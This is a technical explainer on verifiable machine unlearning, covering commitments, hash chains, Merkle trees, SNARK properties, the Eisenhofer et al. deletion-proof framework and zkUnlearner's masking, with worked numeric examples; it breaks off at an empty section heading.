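# Zero-knowledge and succinct proofs that a machine unlearning procedure was carried out

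## Machine unlearning and zero-knowledge proofs

Machine unlearning removes chosen training data and its effects from a trained machine learning model. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. By combining the two, a company can prove that it ran an agreed unlearning procedure on its model while keeping the model and the training data secret.

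Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that, in at least some cases, the company told customers who asked about closing an account that this would permanently delete their photos and videos. According to the FTC complaint, until at least October 2019 it deleted none of these files and kept them indefinitely. Until the FTC intervened, customers who had closed their accounts had only the company's word that their files were deleted. Everalbum had also built face recognition models from users' photos. The settlement, announced in January 2021, required it to delete both the files and the models.

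Deleting a whole model is drastic when, as in most requests, one person wants one record removed. Erasing the record from the company's disks is not enough. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) points to two attacks that need only the trained model. Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training data, and model inversion reconstructs what a typical member of a class looks like. The company therefore has to change the model too, but it has reasons not to, since retraining costs money and a model may get worse with less data.

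Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, assume a company that acts on those reasons and does not carry out the deletion. They give the first cryptographic definition of verifiable unlearning. They also specify that a user can ask to delete a record, which is a training example together with a unique identifier. The company attaches the identifier because two people may hold identical data.

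### Training steps and three ways to unlearn

A model is a function $f_\theta$ whose output depends on a list of numbers $\theta$, its weights. For a record with input $x$ and correct output $y$, a loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's output is from $y$. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving the weights a little in the direction that reduces it fastest:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)$$

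The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move. One such update is a training step. In practice a step usually averages over a batch of records, and training makes several passes, or epochs, through the whole dataset. If $\Delta_{e,d}$ is the change that record $d$ causes in epoch $e$, the finished model is the starting weights plus all the changes:

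$$\theta_m = \theta_{initial} + \sum_{e}\sum_{d \in D} \Delta_{e,d}$$

Each change in this formula depends on the weights at that moment, and so on every record that came before. A record therefore has no separate share of the final weights that the company could simply take out.

A model with a single weight $\theta$ illustrates this. The model predicts one number, the loss on a record with value $y$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$, and the learning rate is 0.5, so each step moves the weight halfway towards $y$. The weight starts at 0, and training goes through four records once. The last column gives the same run without record B.

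| Record | $y$ | Weight, all four records | Weight, without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 2 |
| B | 10 | 2 → 6 | no step |
| C | 2 | 6 → 4 | 2 → 2 |
| D | 6 | 4 → 5 | 2 → 4 |

The owner of B now asks for its deletion.

Exact unlearning means retraining on the retained set alone, that is, on the training records that remain once the forget set (the records to remove) is gone. For a single deleted record $d^*$:

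$$\theta_{m'} = \theta_{initial} + \sum_{e}\sum_{d \in D \setminus \{d^*\}} \Delta'_{e,d}$$

The prime marks changes that the company has to recompute. In the example the result is 4, which is correct only because it is the weight the company would have had if B had never been included.

This approach requires a training run for each request or group of requests. Some designs reduce the amount of retraining. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes one, SISA, which splits the data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each. A deletion then affects only the sub-models whose shards held the record, and their retraining can start from the last weights saved before the record was used.

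Approximate unlearning changes the existing model so as to imitate the result of retraining. Amnesiac unlearning, which Graves and colleagues proposed, does this by subtraction. During training the company stores every change to the weights and a list of which records were in which batch. When a request arrives, it subtracts the changes that involved the record:

$$\theta_{m'} = \theta_m - \sum_{e} \Delta_{e,d^*}$$

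Record B moved the weight by +4, so the result in the example is 5 − 4 = 1, short of 4 because of the steps for C and D. C lowered the weight by 2 only because B had raised it to 6; without B, C would not have moved it. Subtraction removes B's own step but leaves the later steps that depended on it. Graves and colleagues note that, under their method, a model trained on three batches with the second then undone differs from a model trained on the first and third.

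With batches larger than one record there is a second source of error. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) writes the method for a forget set $D_f$ and batches $D_{e,b}$ as

$$\theta - \sum_{e}\sum_{b} \mathbb{1}[D_f \cap D_{e,b} \neq \emptyset]\,\Delta_{e,b}$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the batch contains any record from the forget set and 0 otherwise. The company removes the whole batch update. If batches hold 100 records and training runs for ten epochs, deleting one record undoes ten updates, and in each of them 99 of the 100 records belonged to people who had asked for nothing. Graves and colleagues find the damage small while few batches are involved, and recommend some further training when there are many. Storage is the other cost, since each stored update is as large as the model. For a model with a billion weights, 100,000 steps at two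 bytes per number come to 200 terabytes.

The evidence that amnesiac unlearning works comes from testing it against attacks. Graves and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the standard image collections MNIST and CIFAR-100, removed data from it in several ways and then ran both kinds of attack. Amnesiac unlearning prevented leaks better than the other methods they tried. One of these, continuing to train the old model without the deleted data, left information exposed even after a long time. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the attacks that Graves and colleagues chose to run, and *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* calls the algorithm imperfect and without guarantees.

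Optimization-based unlearning needs no stored history. The company takes the record and runs gradient descent backwards on it, raising the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \hat\eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^*), y^*)$$

It repeats this for a chosen number of steps at an unlearning rate $\hat\eta$. In the example, one step at rate 0.5 takes the weight from 5 to 2.5, and a second takes it to −1.25. One step at rate 0.2 gives exactly 4, but only someone who had already retrained the model would know to choose that rate.

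### Hash commitments, chains and trees

Whichever method the company uses, a proof about its training data means little if the company can choose the data after the request arrives, so it has to commit to the data beforehand. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, compares a commitment to a locked box that one party hands to another while keeping the key. The commitment is hiding because the recipient cannot see inside the box, and binding because the sender can no longer change the contents.

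The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string, often 256 bits long. Some inputs must share a hash because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but if the function is collision-resistant, nobody can find two that do in any realistic time. A company that publishes the hash of its dataset is therefore bound to that dataset.

Eisenhofer and colleagues note that hashes hide records only when there are enough possible inputs. If a record consists of an age and a yes-or-no answer, an outsider can hash every possibility and look for the match. The standard remedy is to hash the record together with a long random number that the company keeps secret.

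With a single hash of the whole dataset, a user would need to see all the other records to check that one record is in it. Hash chains and Merkle trees avoid this. Both start from a separate hash for each record, here $h_A$, $h_B$, $h_C$ and $h_D$.

A hash chain folds them in one after another, beginning from a fixed value $\Psi_0$:

$$\Psi_1 = \mathrm{Hash}(\Psi_0, h_A),\quad \Psi_2 = \mathrm{Hash}(\Psi_1, h_B),\quad \Psi_3 = \mathrm{Hash}(\Psi_2, h_C),\quad \Psi_4 = \mathrm{Hash}(\Psi_3, h_D)$$

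The company publishes $\Psi_4$. To show the owner of B that B is in the chain, it sends $\Psi_1$, $h_C$ and $h_D$. The owner hashes B, works forward from $\Psi_1$ and checks that the last value is $\Psi_4$. Adding a fifth record takes only $\Psi_4$ and the new record's hash, so a verifier can confirm that the list has grown and that nothing already on it has changed. Eisenhofer and colleagues keep their list of deleted records in such a chain so that a company cannot remove a record unnoticed. However, a proof that a record is in the chain can be long, since the owner of the first record in a chain of a million needs nearly a million hashes.

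A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, up to a single root:

```
              root
             /    \
         h_AB      h_CD
         /  \      /  \
      h_A   h_B  h_C   h_D
```

Here $h_{AB}$ is the hash of $h_A$ and $h_B$ together, and the company publishes only the root. To show that B is in the tree, it sends two hashes, $h_A$ and $h_{CD}$. The owner computes $h_B$ from the record, hashes it with $h_A$ to get $h_{AB}$, hashes that with $h_{CD}$, and compares the result with the published root. Doubling the dataset adds one hash to the path, so a million records need about 20. As Thaler explains, the company cannot open one position in the tree to two different records unless it finds a hash collision.

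Merkle trees are in everyday use. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the version for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. It adds one marker byte before a record and a different one before a pair of hashes, then hashes the result. Without the markers, someone could present the pair $h_A$, $h_B$ as a record. If three records are added to the four above, a verifier who kept the old root needs only one more hash, covering the three new records, to confirm that the first four are still there unchanged. Deletions have no such shortcut, because removing B changes the root, and the old and new roots alone do not show an outsider what the company removed.

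### Statement, witness, prover and verifier

A commitment fixes the data and the weights but does not show what the company did with them. One way to check is to re-run the training, but the company would have to hand over its data, weights and random seeds. Even then, a match would prove little, because, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *zkUnlearner*, a company can imitate a deleted record's updates with updates from other records. Another way is hardware attestation, in which a protected area of a processor runs the procedure and signs a digest of the result. The user then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that the chip leaks nothing.

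A cryptographic proof requires neither the handover nor the special chip. The prover runs the computation and makes the proof, and the verifier checks it. The statement is what the prover claims, and both parties know it. The witness is the private information that makes the statement true. Thaler gives the example of a hospital that publishes the hash of its patient database and later wants to prove that it ran a certain analysis on the database. The hash and the result of the analysis are public, and the database is the witness. The proof has to show both that the analysis of this database gives this result and that the database has the published hash.

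For unlearning, the public part consists of the agreed procedure and commitments to the model and dataset before and after the deletion. The witness consists of the weights and records themselves. The company is usually the prover, and the verifier is the user or an auditor acting for many users. In *ZK-APEX* (2025), these roles are reversed. A phone or similar device holds a personalized model and proves to the model's provider that it has removed certain data.

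Most of this research uses SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge). A SNARK has three algorithms. Setup produces public parameters for one kind of statement, Prove takes the statement and the witness and returns a proof, and Verify takes the statement and the proof and returns yes or no. Before setup, the prover has to express the whole computation, including the training steps, as additions and multiplications in a finite field. "Non-interactive" means that the proof is a single message that any number of users can check without questioning the company.

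Five properties matter.

- Completeness: an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. Without it, a company that had retrained its model properly could still fail the check.
- Soundness: a prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with a probability small enough to ignore. Thaler mentions 2⁻¹²⁸ as a typical bound. Without it, a company that had done nothing could still produce a valid proof.
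- Knowledge soundness: a prover who passes the check must actually know a witness. Without it, a company could publish a random string as the "hash" of a dataset it never had.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Without it, a proof could leak the weights or other people's records, or expose the very record that someone wanted gone.
- Succinctness: the proof is much shorter than the witness and, on the stricter definitions, also much faster to check than the computation. Without it, each user might have to download something the size of the training data, or do as much work as the retraining itself.

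A proof system is called an "argument" when its soundness holds only against provers with realistic computing power. Someone who could break the underlying cryptography could also prove false statements. Completeness can also be imperfect. In the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues, an honest company could not produce its proof if a new record happened to have the same hash as a deleted one, but the chance of this is negligible.

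Knowledge soundness matters when a proof involves hashes because it requires the prover to know a dataset with the given hash, not just show that one exists. For practically any 256-bit string there is some dataset with that hash, so the claim that such a dataset exists is true but uninformative. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, make the same point with collisions in the hash function SHA-256. Anyone can prove that collisions exist by counting inputs and outputs, without knowing a single one. Cryptographers define "knowing" precisely with an extractor, an efficient algorithm that can recover the witness from any prover who passes the check.

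A proof can be zero-knowledge even though an extractor can recover the witness from the prover, because the extractor has powers that a verifier lacks. For instance, it can rewind the prover to an earlier point and put a different question to it. Zero knowledge is defined using a simulator, an efficient algorithm that, without access to the witness, produces output that nobody can tell apart from real proofs. A verifier therefore learns nothing from a real proof that it could not have learned by running the simulator itself.

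### Succinct, zero-knowledge and effective

People often say "ZK proof" when they mean a short one. In a16z crypto's *17 misconceptions about SNARKs (and why they hold us back)*, Thaler criticizes this usage, citing "ZK-rollups", systems that process blockchain transactions in bulk. Most of them use proofs that are succinct but not zero-knowledge, which spare the verifier from repeating a long computation on public inputs. A developer who sees "ZK" on a software library may wrongly assume that it protects private data and build on it. For unlearning, Balan and colleagues suggest that hiding which data the company removed may be unnecessary, because the parties often have to know that anyway. This reasoning does not cover the model's weights or other people's records.

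A proof can also be zero-knowledge but slow to check. Eisenhofer and colleagues built their system on Spartan, which has two variants, and ran most of their tests with the one whose checking time grows in proportion to the size of the computation. For a linear regression on 100 records with ten features each, the proof of training took about four and a half minutes to make and more than a minute and a half to check. With the other variant, checking took one second, but proving took about 34 minutes and the user had to do about eight minutes of one-time preparation. Whether the first variant counts as succinct depends on the definition. Eisenhofer and colleagues require a SNARK's checking time to grow more slowly than the size of the computation. Thaler requires only that the proof be short, and calls proofs that are also quick to check "work-saving".

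Neither property ensures that the procedure removes the record's influence. In the example with four records, the company could prove that it ran amnesiac unlearning correctly and arrived at a weight of 1. The proof would be valid even though the weight would differ by 3 from that of a model trained without B. The company and its users could even agree on a procedure that leaves the weights unchanged, and the company could prove that it had followed that procedure. By contrast, certified removal, a method that Chuan Guo and others published in 2020, puts a mathematical limit on how much a deleted record can still influence the model. But as Eisenhofer and colleagues point out, the limit holds only if the company really ran the algorithm, and the method gives users no way to check that.

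## What a proof of unlearning states

Eisenhofer and colleagues designed a framework to give users that missing check. They first posted it in 2022 and published the final version in 2025 at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The framework assumes that the company may cheat at any point and that users can ask at any time to have records added or deleted. The company must produce a proof for every change to the model.

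### Why one proof is not enough

A proof that the company ran the agreed unlearning procedure on its current model does not show how the company arrived at that model. In the example with four records, amnesiac unlearning subtracts the stored change for record B, which was +4. A company that never had to prove its training could have stored 0 instead, subtracted 0 from the weight of 5, and truthfully proved that it followed the procedure. Research on unlearning methods commonly assumes honest training, but Eisenhofer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this while suspecting the same company of cheating on deletions.

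A proof of unlearning also doesn't cover later training. Suppose the company deletes B, proves it, and puts B back the next time it trains. The proof was correct when the company made it and remains valid, but the current model has learned from B again.

The company therefore has to prove every change to the model, starting from the initial weights. It also has to link the proofs, so that a deletion in one round still binds the company in every later round.

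### Three agreed functions

Before the first round, the company and its users agree on three functions, which Eisenhofer and colleagues call admissible functions:

$$(st, m) = f_I(pp) \qquad (st', m') = f_T(st, D^+) \qquad (st', m') = f_U(st, U^+)$$

The initialization function $f_I$ takes public settings $pp$, such as the learning rate, and returns the initial model $m$. The training function $f_T$ updates the model with a set $D^+$ of new records, and the unlearning function $f_U$ updates it for a set $U^+$ of records to delete. All three are deterministic. Any randomness training needs comes from a pseudorandom generator with a seed in the settings, so the same inputs always lead to the same weights.

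The state $st$ holds the data from earlier rounds that the functions use. For exact unlearning, it contains the training records, because $f_U$ retrains on those that remain. For amnesiac unlearning, it contains the current weights and all the stored changes.

Alongside the model, the framework tracks a dataset $D$, which Eisenhofer and colleagues call the conceptual dataset. A deletion turns $D$ into $D \setminus U^+$, regardless of how $f_U$ changed the weights. With exact unlearning, the conceptual dataset is the data that produced the model, but with approximate unlearning it need not be. For example, after amnesiac unlearning of record B, the framework would list A, C and D as the data behind the model, although training on those three gives a different weight.

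The framework leaves the choice of functions to the parties. Eisenhofer and colleagues compare this to TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, in which the browser and server first agree on a set of ciphers and a weak choice undermines the security of the connection. Unlike browsers, which choose from a short list of ciphers that cryptographers have vetted, the users of a photo app have no comparable list of unlearning procedures and can hardly negotiate with the company.

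### The four-part commitment

Each round is either a training round or an unlearning round. The company collects requests, handles them together, and at the end of round $i$ publishes four hashes:

$$\mathrm{com}_i = (h_{st,i},\; h_{m,i},\; h_{D,i},\; h_{U,i})$$

They commit the company to the state, the model, the training list and the deletion list. Both lists contain only hashes of records, and the company folds each list into a hash chain. It hashes a record by starting from the identifier, then adding the input features one by one, and finally the correct output.

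The deletion list can only grow, unlike the training list, which can also shrink. The company needs only the hashes of deleted records to continue the protocol, so it can erase the originals. The protocol does not prove that the company has erased them.

With each commitment after the first, the company publishes a SNARK that links $\mathrm{com}_{i-1}$ to $\mathrm{com}_i$. To check it, verifiers need only the proof, the public hashes, and knowledge of whether the company trained or unlearned, because each operation has its own circuit.

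### What the circuits check

In round 0 the company proves that both lists are empty and that $\mathrm{com}_0$ contains the hashes of its initial state and model. Otherwise it could start from a model that it had already trained on users' records. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe this proof as covering the execution of $f_I$, but the initialization circuit in their paper only compares hashes and never runs $f_I$. Since $f_I$ is deterministic and its settings are public, anyone can check the initialization by running $f_I$, hashing the results and comparing them with $\mathrm{com}_0$.

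For a training round, the private inputs are the previous state, the deletion list and the new records $D^+$. The training circuit then goes through these steps:

1. Hash the private deletion list and compare the result with $h_{U,i-1}$. The company cannot use a shortened list.
2. Hash the new records, append them to the training chain that ends in $h_{D,i-1}$, and compare the result with $h_{D,i}$. The earlier entries stay as they were.
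3. Check that $h_{U,i}$ equals $h_{U,i-1}$. Training leaves the deletion list alone.
4. Check that none of the new records is on the deletion list.
5. Hash the private state and compare the result with $h_{st,i-1}$. The company has to continue from where the last round ended.
6. Run $f_T$ on the state and the new records.
7. Hash the new state and model and compare the results with $h_{st,i}$ and $h_{m,i}$.

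Steps 2, 4 and 6 all use the same set $D^+$, so the company cannot list one set of records and train on another. The inputs do not include the hash of the previous model. If training continues from the previous weights, the state must include those weights.

For an unlearning round, the private inputs are the previous state, the training list and the records to delete:

1. Hash the private training list and compare the result with $h_{D,i-1}$.
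2. Hash the records in $U^+$ and take them off the training list.
3. Append the same hashes to the deletion chain that ends in $h_{U,i-1}$, and compare the result with $h_{U,i}$.
4. Hash the shortened training list and compare the result with $h_{D,i}$.
5. Hash the private state and compare the result with $h_{st,i-1}$.
6. Run $f_U$ on the state and the records in $U^+$.
7. Hash the new state and model and compare the results with $h_{st,i}$ and $h_{m,i}$.

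A valid proof of unlearning therefore states that the company knows a state, a training list and a set of records for which all of these comparisons hold. In symbols, with $\mathcal{H}_D$ for the old training list and $\mathcal{H}_{U^+}$ for the hashes of the records to delete, the part about the data is

$$h_{D,i-1} = \mathrm{Chain}(\mathcal{H}_D), \quad h_{D,i} = \mathrm{Chain}(\mathcal{H}_D \setminus \mathcal{H}_{U^+}), \quad h_{U,i} = \mathrm{Append}(h_{U,i-1}, \mathcal{H}_{U^+})$$

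and the part about the model is

$$(st_i, m_i) = f_U(st_{i-1}, U^+)$$

where the states and the model have the published hashes.

Unlike appending to a chain, removing an entry or searching for one requires the whole list. The unlearning circuit therefore hashes the full training list before and after the deletion. With a million records, one deletion takes about two million hashes, even if $f_U$ itself requires little computation. The training circuit has to hash every deletion since the start, so its computation grows as deletions accumulate.

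The unlearning circuit does not check that a record was on the training list. Removing an absent record leaves the list unchanged, and all the comparisons still hold. An owner who wants evidence that the company had trained on the record needs a separate proof that the record was on the earlier training list.

### Proving absence through the deletion list

The owner of a deleted record wants to know that it is not in the training data. A hash chain is badly suited to showing this directly, because the company would have to go through every entry. Showing that a record is in a chain is much easier, so the company proves that the record is on the deletion list. If the two lists have no entry in common, it cannot also be on the training list:

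$$h \in \mathcal{H}_U \;\text{ and }\; \mathcal{H}_U \cap \mathcal{H}_D = \emptyset \;\Rightarrow\; h \notin \mathcal{H}_D$$

The circuits ensure that no record is on both the training list and the deletion list at the end of a round. Both lists start empty. A training round adds only records that are not on the deletion list, and an unlearning round removes records from the training list as it adds them to the deletion list.

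The company sends each owner a path in the deletion chain to check against $h_{U,i}$. The path consists of the chain's value just before the owner's record and the hashes of any records that come after it in the same batch. The path stays short even when the chain is long, because the company sends it in the same round as the deletion.

A company that ignores a request cannot produce this path for the owner, so the owner will notice. The protocol does not force the company to act.

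### An example with five records

This example numbers the four earlier records 1 to 4 and adds a fifth with $y = 8$. The model and the training rule stay the same. The company uses exact unlearning, so the state contains the training records.

| Round | Operation | Weight | Training list | Deletion list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initialize | 0 | empty | empty |
| 1 | Train on records 1 to 5 | 6.5 | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4, h_5$ | empty |
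| 2 | Delete record 3 | 7 | $h_1, h_2, h_4, h_5$ | $h_3$ |

An empty list has the fixed hash $\Psi_0$. After round 2, the published hash of the deletion list is $\mathrm{Hash}(\Psi_0, h_3)$. The company sends the owner of record 3 a path containing only $\Psi_0$. The owner hashes the record to get $h_3$, combines it with $\Psi_0$ and obtains the published hash.

In round 3 the company wants to train on record 3 again. It has several ways to try.

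- It can put record 3 in $D^+$ and enter the true deletion list. The list has the right hash, but the circuit finds $h_3$ both among the new records and on the deletion list, and the overlap check fails.
- It can enter an empty deletion list instead. Now there is no overlap, but the empty list has the hash $\Psi_0$, which differs from the published $\mathrm{Hash}(\Psi_0, h_3)$.
- It can try to clear the list for good by publishing $\Psi_0$ as the new deletion hash. The circuit requires the deletion hash to stay the same in a training round, so this fails too.
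- It can leave record 3 out of $D^+$ and hide it in the state, among the records from earlier rounds. The altered state then no longer matches $h_{st,2}$.

All of these attempts start from $\mathrm{com}_2$. If the company starts instead from $\mathrm{com}_1$, the commitment from before the deletion, it can produce a valid proof for another round of training with record 3 still included. A verifier who has already accepted $\mathrm{com}_2$ will reject that proof, but a new one who has only seen $\mathrm{com}_1$ will accept it. Verifiers therefore need to be sure that they all see the same sequence of commitments. A public log, like those used for website certificates, could provide this assurance.

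The circuits match a record by its identifier and contents together, so the same photo under a new identifier would pass as a new record. Eisenhofer and colleagues say that a system should allow a deleted record to return if someone explicitly asks for it, but their construction cannot remove an entry from the deletion list. A user who changes their mind would have to submit the data as a new record.

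### The security game

Eisenhofer and colleagues define security through a game in which the company is the attacker. It chooses all the records and decides which to add or delete in each round. After $\ell$ rounds, it hands over all its commitments and proofs, along with one record, the round $k$ in which it deleted that record, and the path it would have sent to the record's owner.

An extractor runs alongside the company and outputs the datasets $D_0, \dots, D_\ell$ behind the commitments. The definition needs the extractor because many datasets share any given hash, so "the record is in the training data again" has a clear meaning only once the company's dataset is identified.

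The company wins if all of the following hold:

- each extracted dataset matches the published commitment to the data;
- every proof passes verification, and so does the path for the named record;
- the record left the dataset in round $k$ and is in $D_\ell$, with $k < \ell$.

The protocol is secure if every company with realistic computing power has at most a negligible probability of winning. Because the company picks the records, the guarantee also covers records designed to help it cheat.

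The game covers only re-adding a record. A company that runs $f_U$ incorrectly but never re-adds the record does not win. It would still fail to produce a valid proof of unlearning, because the SNARK is sound.

### Why the company cannot win

The security proof assumes that the company has won and derives a contradiction. It relies on the SNARK's soundness and knowledge soundness, and on the hash function's collision resistance.

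Because the proofs have knowledge soundness, an extractor can recover the prover's private inputs for each valid proof, including the records added or deleted in that round. Starting from the empty $D_0$, the extractor adds $D^+$ after each training round and removes $U^+$ after each unlearning round to reconstruct every dataset up to $D_\ell$.

Each SNARK covers a single round, so a company might try to end one round with one state and begin the next with another. Both states would need the same published hash, and collision resistance makes finding such a pair computationally infeasible. The same argument applies to the two lists. Anyone who ran the agreed functions on the extracted datasets from the beginning would therefore get the same states and models.

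The named record's path leads to the deletion hash of round $k$. By collision resistance, the path cannot belong to another record or another list, so the record was on the deletion list in that round.

In every later training round, the company has proved that the deletion hash did not change, and in every later unlearning round, that it only appended to the deletion list. Unless the company broke soundness by proving a false statement, or found a hash collision, the record is still on that list in round $\ell$. The training list and the deletion list have no entry in common, so the record cannot be in $D_\ell$, as it would have to be for the company to win.

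### From Merkle trees to hash chains

In the first version of the framework, Eisenhofer and colleagues used one Merkle tree for the training data and another, append-only tree for the deleted data. The commitment had three parts and did not include a state. In each round the company made one "proof of update", consisting of two SNARKs, for both additions and deletions. One SNARK retrained the model from scratch on the whole current dataset and compared hashes. The other confirmed that the lists of training and deleted data had no entry in common.

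That version covered only exact unlearning because, according to Eisenhofer and colleagues, defining approximate unlearning was still an open problem. Retraining from scratch uses nothing from earlier rounds, so the protocol needed neither a state nor a proof of the initial model.

The final version added the three functions and the state, which extended the framework to amnesiac and optimization-based unlearning but weakened what a proof shows. In the first version, a valid proof meant that training on the current dataset produces the current model, whereas in the final version it means that the company reached the current model by applying the agreed functions in sequence. The two statements are equivalent only if $f_U$ retrains the model.

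Replacing trees with chains made less difference for deleted records than for training data. The first version's append-only tree grew by one record at a time. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' example, the path for a deleted record consisted of the root of the subtree below it and the hash of the record deleted next, and a path in the later chain has the same form. For training data, a proof that a record is on the list can now be long.

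### Who checks the updates

A deleted record stays protected only while someone checks the later proofs. The proof for round 2 shows the owner of record 3 that the company has deleted it, but only the proof for round 3 can show that the company has not added it back. If checking took as long as it did in the small linear regression test, each user would need almost ten hours of computing a year to check one training update a day.

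Balan and colleagues see this as a limitation of the system, since users would have to keep watching for updates, which is often impractical. They propose that regulators or trusted third parties do the checking.

Eisenhofer and colleagues had already offered two answers. The first is that not every user has to check. If a majority of honest users verify the updates, someone who leaves after confirming a deletion remains protected. In practice, users would also need a way to report invalid proofs, and the company would have to be penalized for them. In principle, even one careful user could be enough, because an invalid proof fails for everyone and others can confirm the report. But the protection would fail if every user relied on others to check.

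Their other answer is an auditor who verifies all the updates and shares the results with users. The auditor could be a company with no reason to collude, such as another cloud provider, or there could be several independent auditors. They give the example of WhatsApp, where Meta announced that a third party would verify the records of users' encryption keys. The owner of a deleted record still checks the path personally, which took less than a second in the tests. Users who rely on an auditor have to trust it, but the auditor does not need to see the data or the weights, and anyone who doubts the auditor can check the same proofs.

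Some applications need fewer proofs. Eisenhofer and colleagues mention biomedical studies that collect data once and afterwards only delete it. Such a study needs one proof of training, or none if the participants trust the initial training, and after that it needs only proofs of unlearning.

Making each proof cover the one before it would reduce the burden. Balan and colleagues suggest this approach, known as incrementally verifiable computation, for linking the stages of an AI system's development, from preparing the data to answering queries. If a company applied it to the rounds of this protocol, a user who returned after a hundred updates would need to check only the latest proof. The company would have more to prove in each round, since the circuit would also have to verify the previous proof.

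Even if a user has checked every round, the company could carry out the protocol on one model and keep answering queries with the old one. Balan and colleagues point out that the framework cannot detect this. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat it as a separate problem and refer to proofs of inference, which show that a particular answer came from a particular model. Such a proof could refer to the hash $h_{m,i}$ already in the commitment, but the company would have to make an additional proof for each answer that a user wants to check.

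## Hiding the data and the deletion request

Anyone can see the values that the company publishes for checking, including people who want to know who asked for a deletion. In the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues, the company publishes four hashes, a SNARK and the type of operation in every round.

### What the hash lists reveal

Because training and unlearning have separate circuits, verifiers learn when deletions happen. They also learn how many, because each circuit has a fixed size and the unlearning circuit must have room for every record in the forget set. If the only deletion in March comes a week after a customer's public complaint, the timing alone suggests whose record it was. With exact unlearning, the company could hide the number of real deletions by adding invented records to each batch of requests, since the circuit accepts records that were never on the training list.

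The company publishes only the final hash of each list, so Wang and colleagues overstate the leak when they say that the design also makes public the hashes of deleted records and their positions. Outsiders can still sometimes test guesses about a single record, because Eisenhofer and colleagues hash records without adding a secret random number.

A round with only one deletion makes this easy. The new hash of the deletion list is then

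$$h_{U,i} = \mathrm{Hash}(h_{U,i-1}, h_d)$$

and both list hashes are public. An outsider can guess the record, compute $h_d$ and see whether the equation holds. If a record consists of a customer number and eleven yes-or-no answers, each customer has 2,048 possible records, which a laptop can try in seconds. Someone who knows the customer number and already has a copy of the record doesn't even need to guess, and can confirm that its owner wanted it deleted.

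If the company deletes several records in one round, an outsider has to guess all of them correctly at once. The owner of a deleted record can test guesses about each later record in the batch separately, because the path the company sends to the owner contains those records' hashes. A secret random number in each hash would prevent all such guessing, as would a long random identifier that only the company and the record's owner know.

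Eisenhofer and colleagues leave a formal definition of privacy to future work, and their security theorem does not cover privacy. The theorem requires the SNARK to be complete, sound and knowledge-sound, but not zero-knowledge.

### A secret bit for each record

zkUnlearner, which Wang and colleagues presented in September 2025, hides which records the company deletes and how many. The company commits to its dataset once and never changes that commitment. It also commits to a mask with one bit per record, 1 for a retained record and 0 for a deleted one. It then retrains the model and, in the gradient formula, multiplies each record's error by its bit.

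The following linear regression has two features and predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Both weights are currently 1, and the error is the prediction minus the correct output $y$. The owner of data point B has asked for it to be deleted.

| Record | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y$ | Prediction | Error | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 10 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
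| D | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | −2 | 1 |

With $e_i$ for the error and $b_i$ for the bit of record $i$, the gradient for weight $w_j$ is

$$g_j = \frac{1}{\hat N}\sum_{i} x_{i,j}\, b_i\, e_i, \qquad \hat N = \sum_i b_i$$

If all four bits were 1, the gradients would be $(-1-5+4-6)/4 = -2$ and $(-2-20+4-2)/4 = -5$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weights would move to 1.2 and 1.5. With B's bit at 0, the gradients are $(-1+0+4-6)/3 = -1$ and $(-2+0+4-2)/3 = 0$, and the weights move to 1.1 and 1. Training on A, C and D alone gives the same result. The company applies the mask at every step, starting from the initial weights, so B never affects the new model.

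The circuit has to count the 1s in the mask, since dividing by 4 instead of 3 would give a different gradient. It also has to check that every entry is 0 or 1. Otherwise the company could enter a 2 and give any record double weight.

An owner tells the company privately which bits to set to 0. The company then publishes a new mask commitment for every owner, including those who requested no deletions and whose bits are all 1, so outsiders cannot tell who deleted something. Each owner checks and signs their own commitment. The commitments also need a secret random number here, because an outsider could otherwise try all 16 possible masks for an owner with four records. Outsiders still see that a round took place, but the company could run rounds on a fixed schedule whether or not anyone has made a request. Collecting the signatures is harder, because a service with millions of users could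 hardly get one from every user in every round.

To make deletions permanent, the circuit combines each new mask with the previous one using AND, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1:

$$b_t^{new} = b_{t-1} \mathbin{\&} b_t$$

After B's deletion the mask is 1011. Suppose D's owner now asks for deletion, and the company enters 1110 to try to bring B back at the same time. The circuit computes 1011 & 1110 = 1010, which deletes D and keeps B deleted. The mask replaces the append-only deletion list, so the company no longer has to search or rehash a list of records.

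Masking also prevents the company from erasing B's data, because every later proof refers to the original commitment and needs that data as part of the witness. In the hash-list design, the company can erase the data and keep only the hash. Masked records also take as much computation to prove as retained ones, so proving does not get faster as deletions accumulate.

### Deleting features and changing labels

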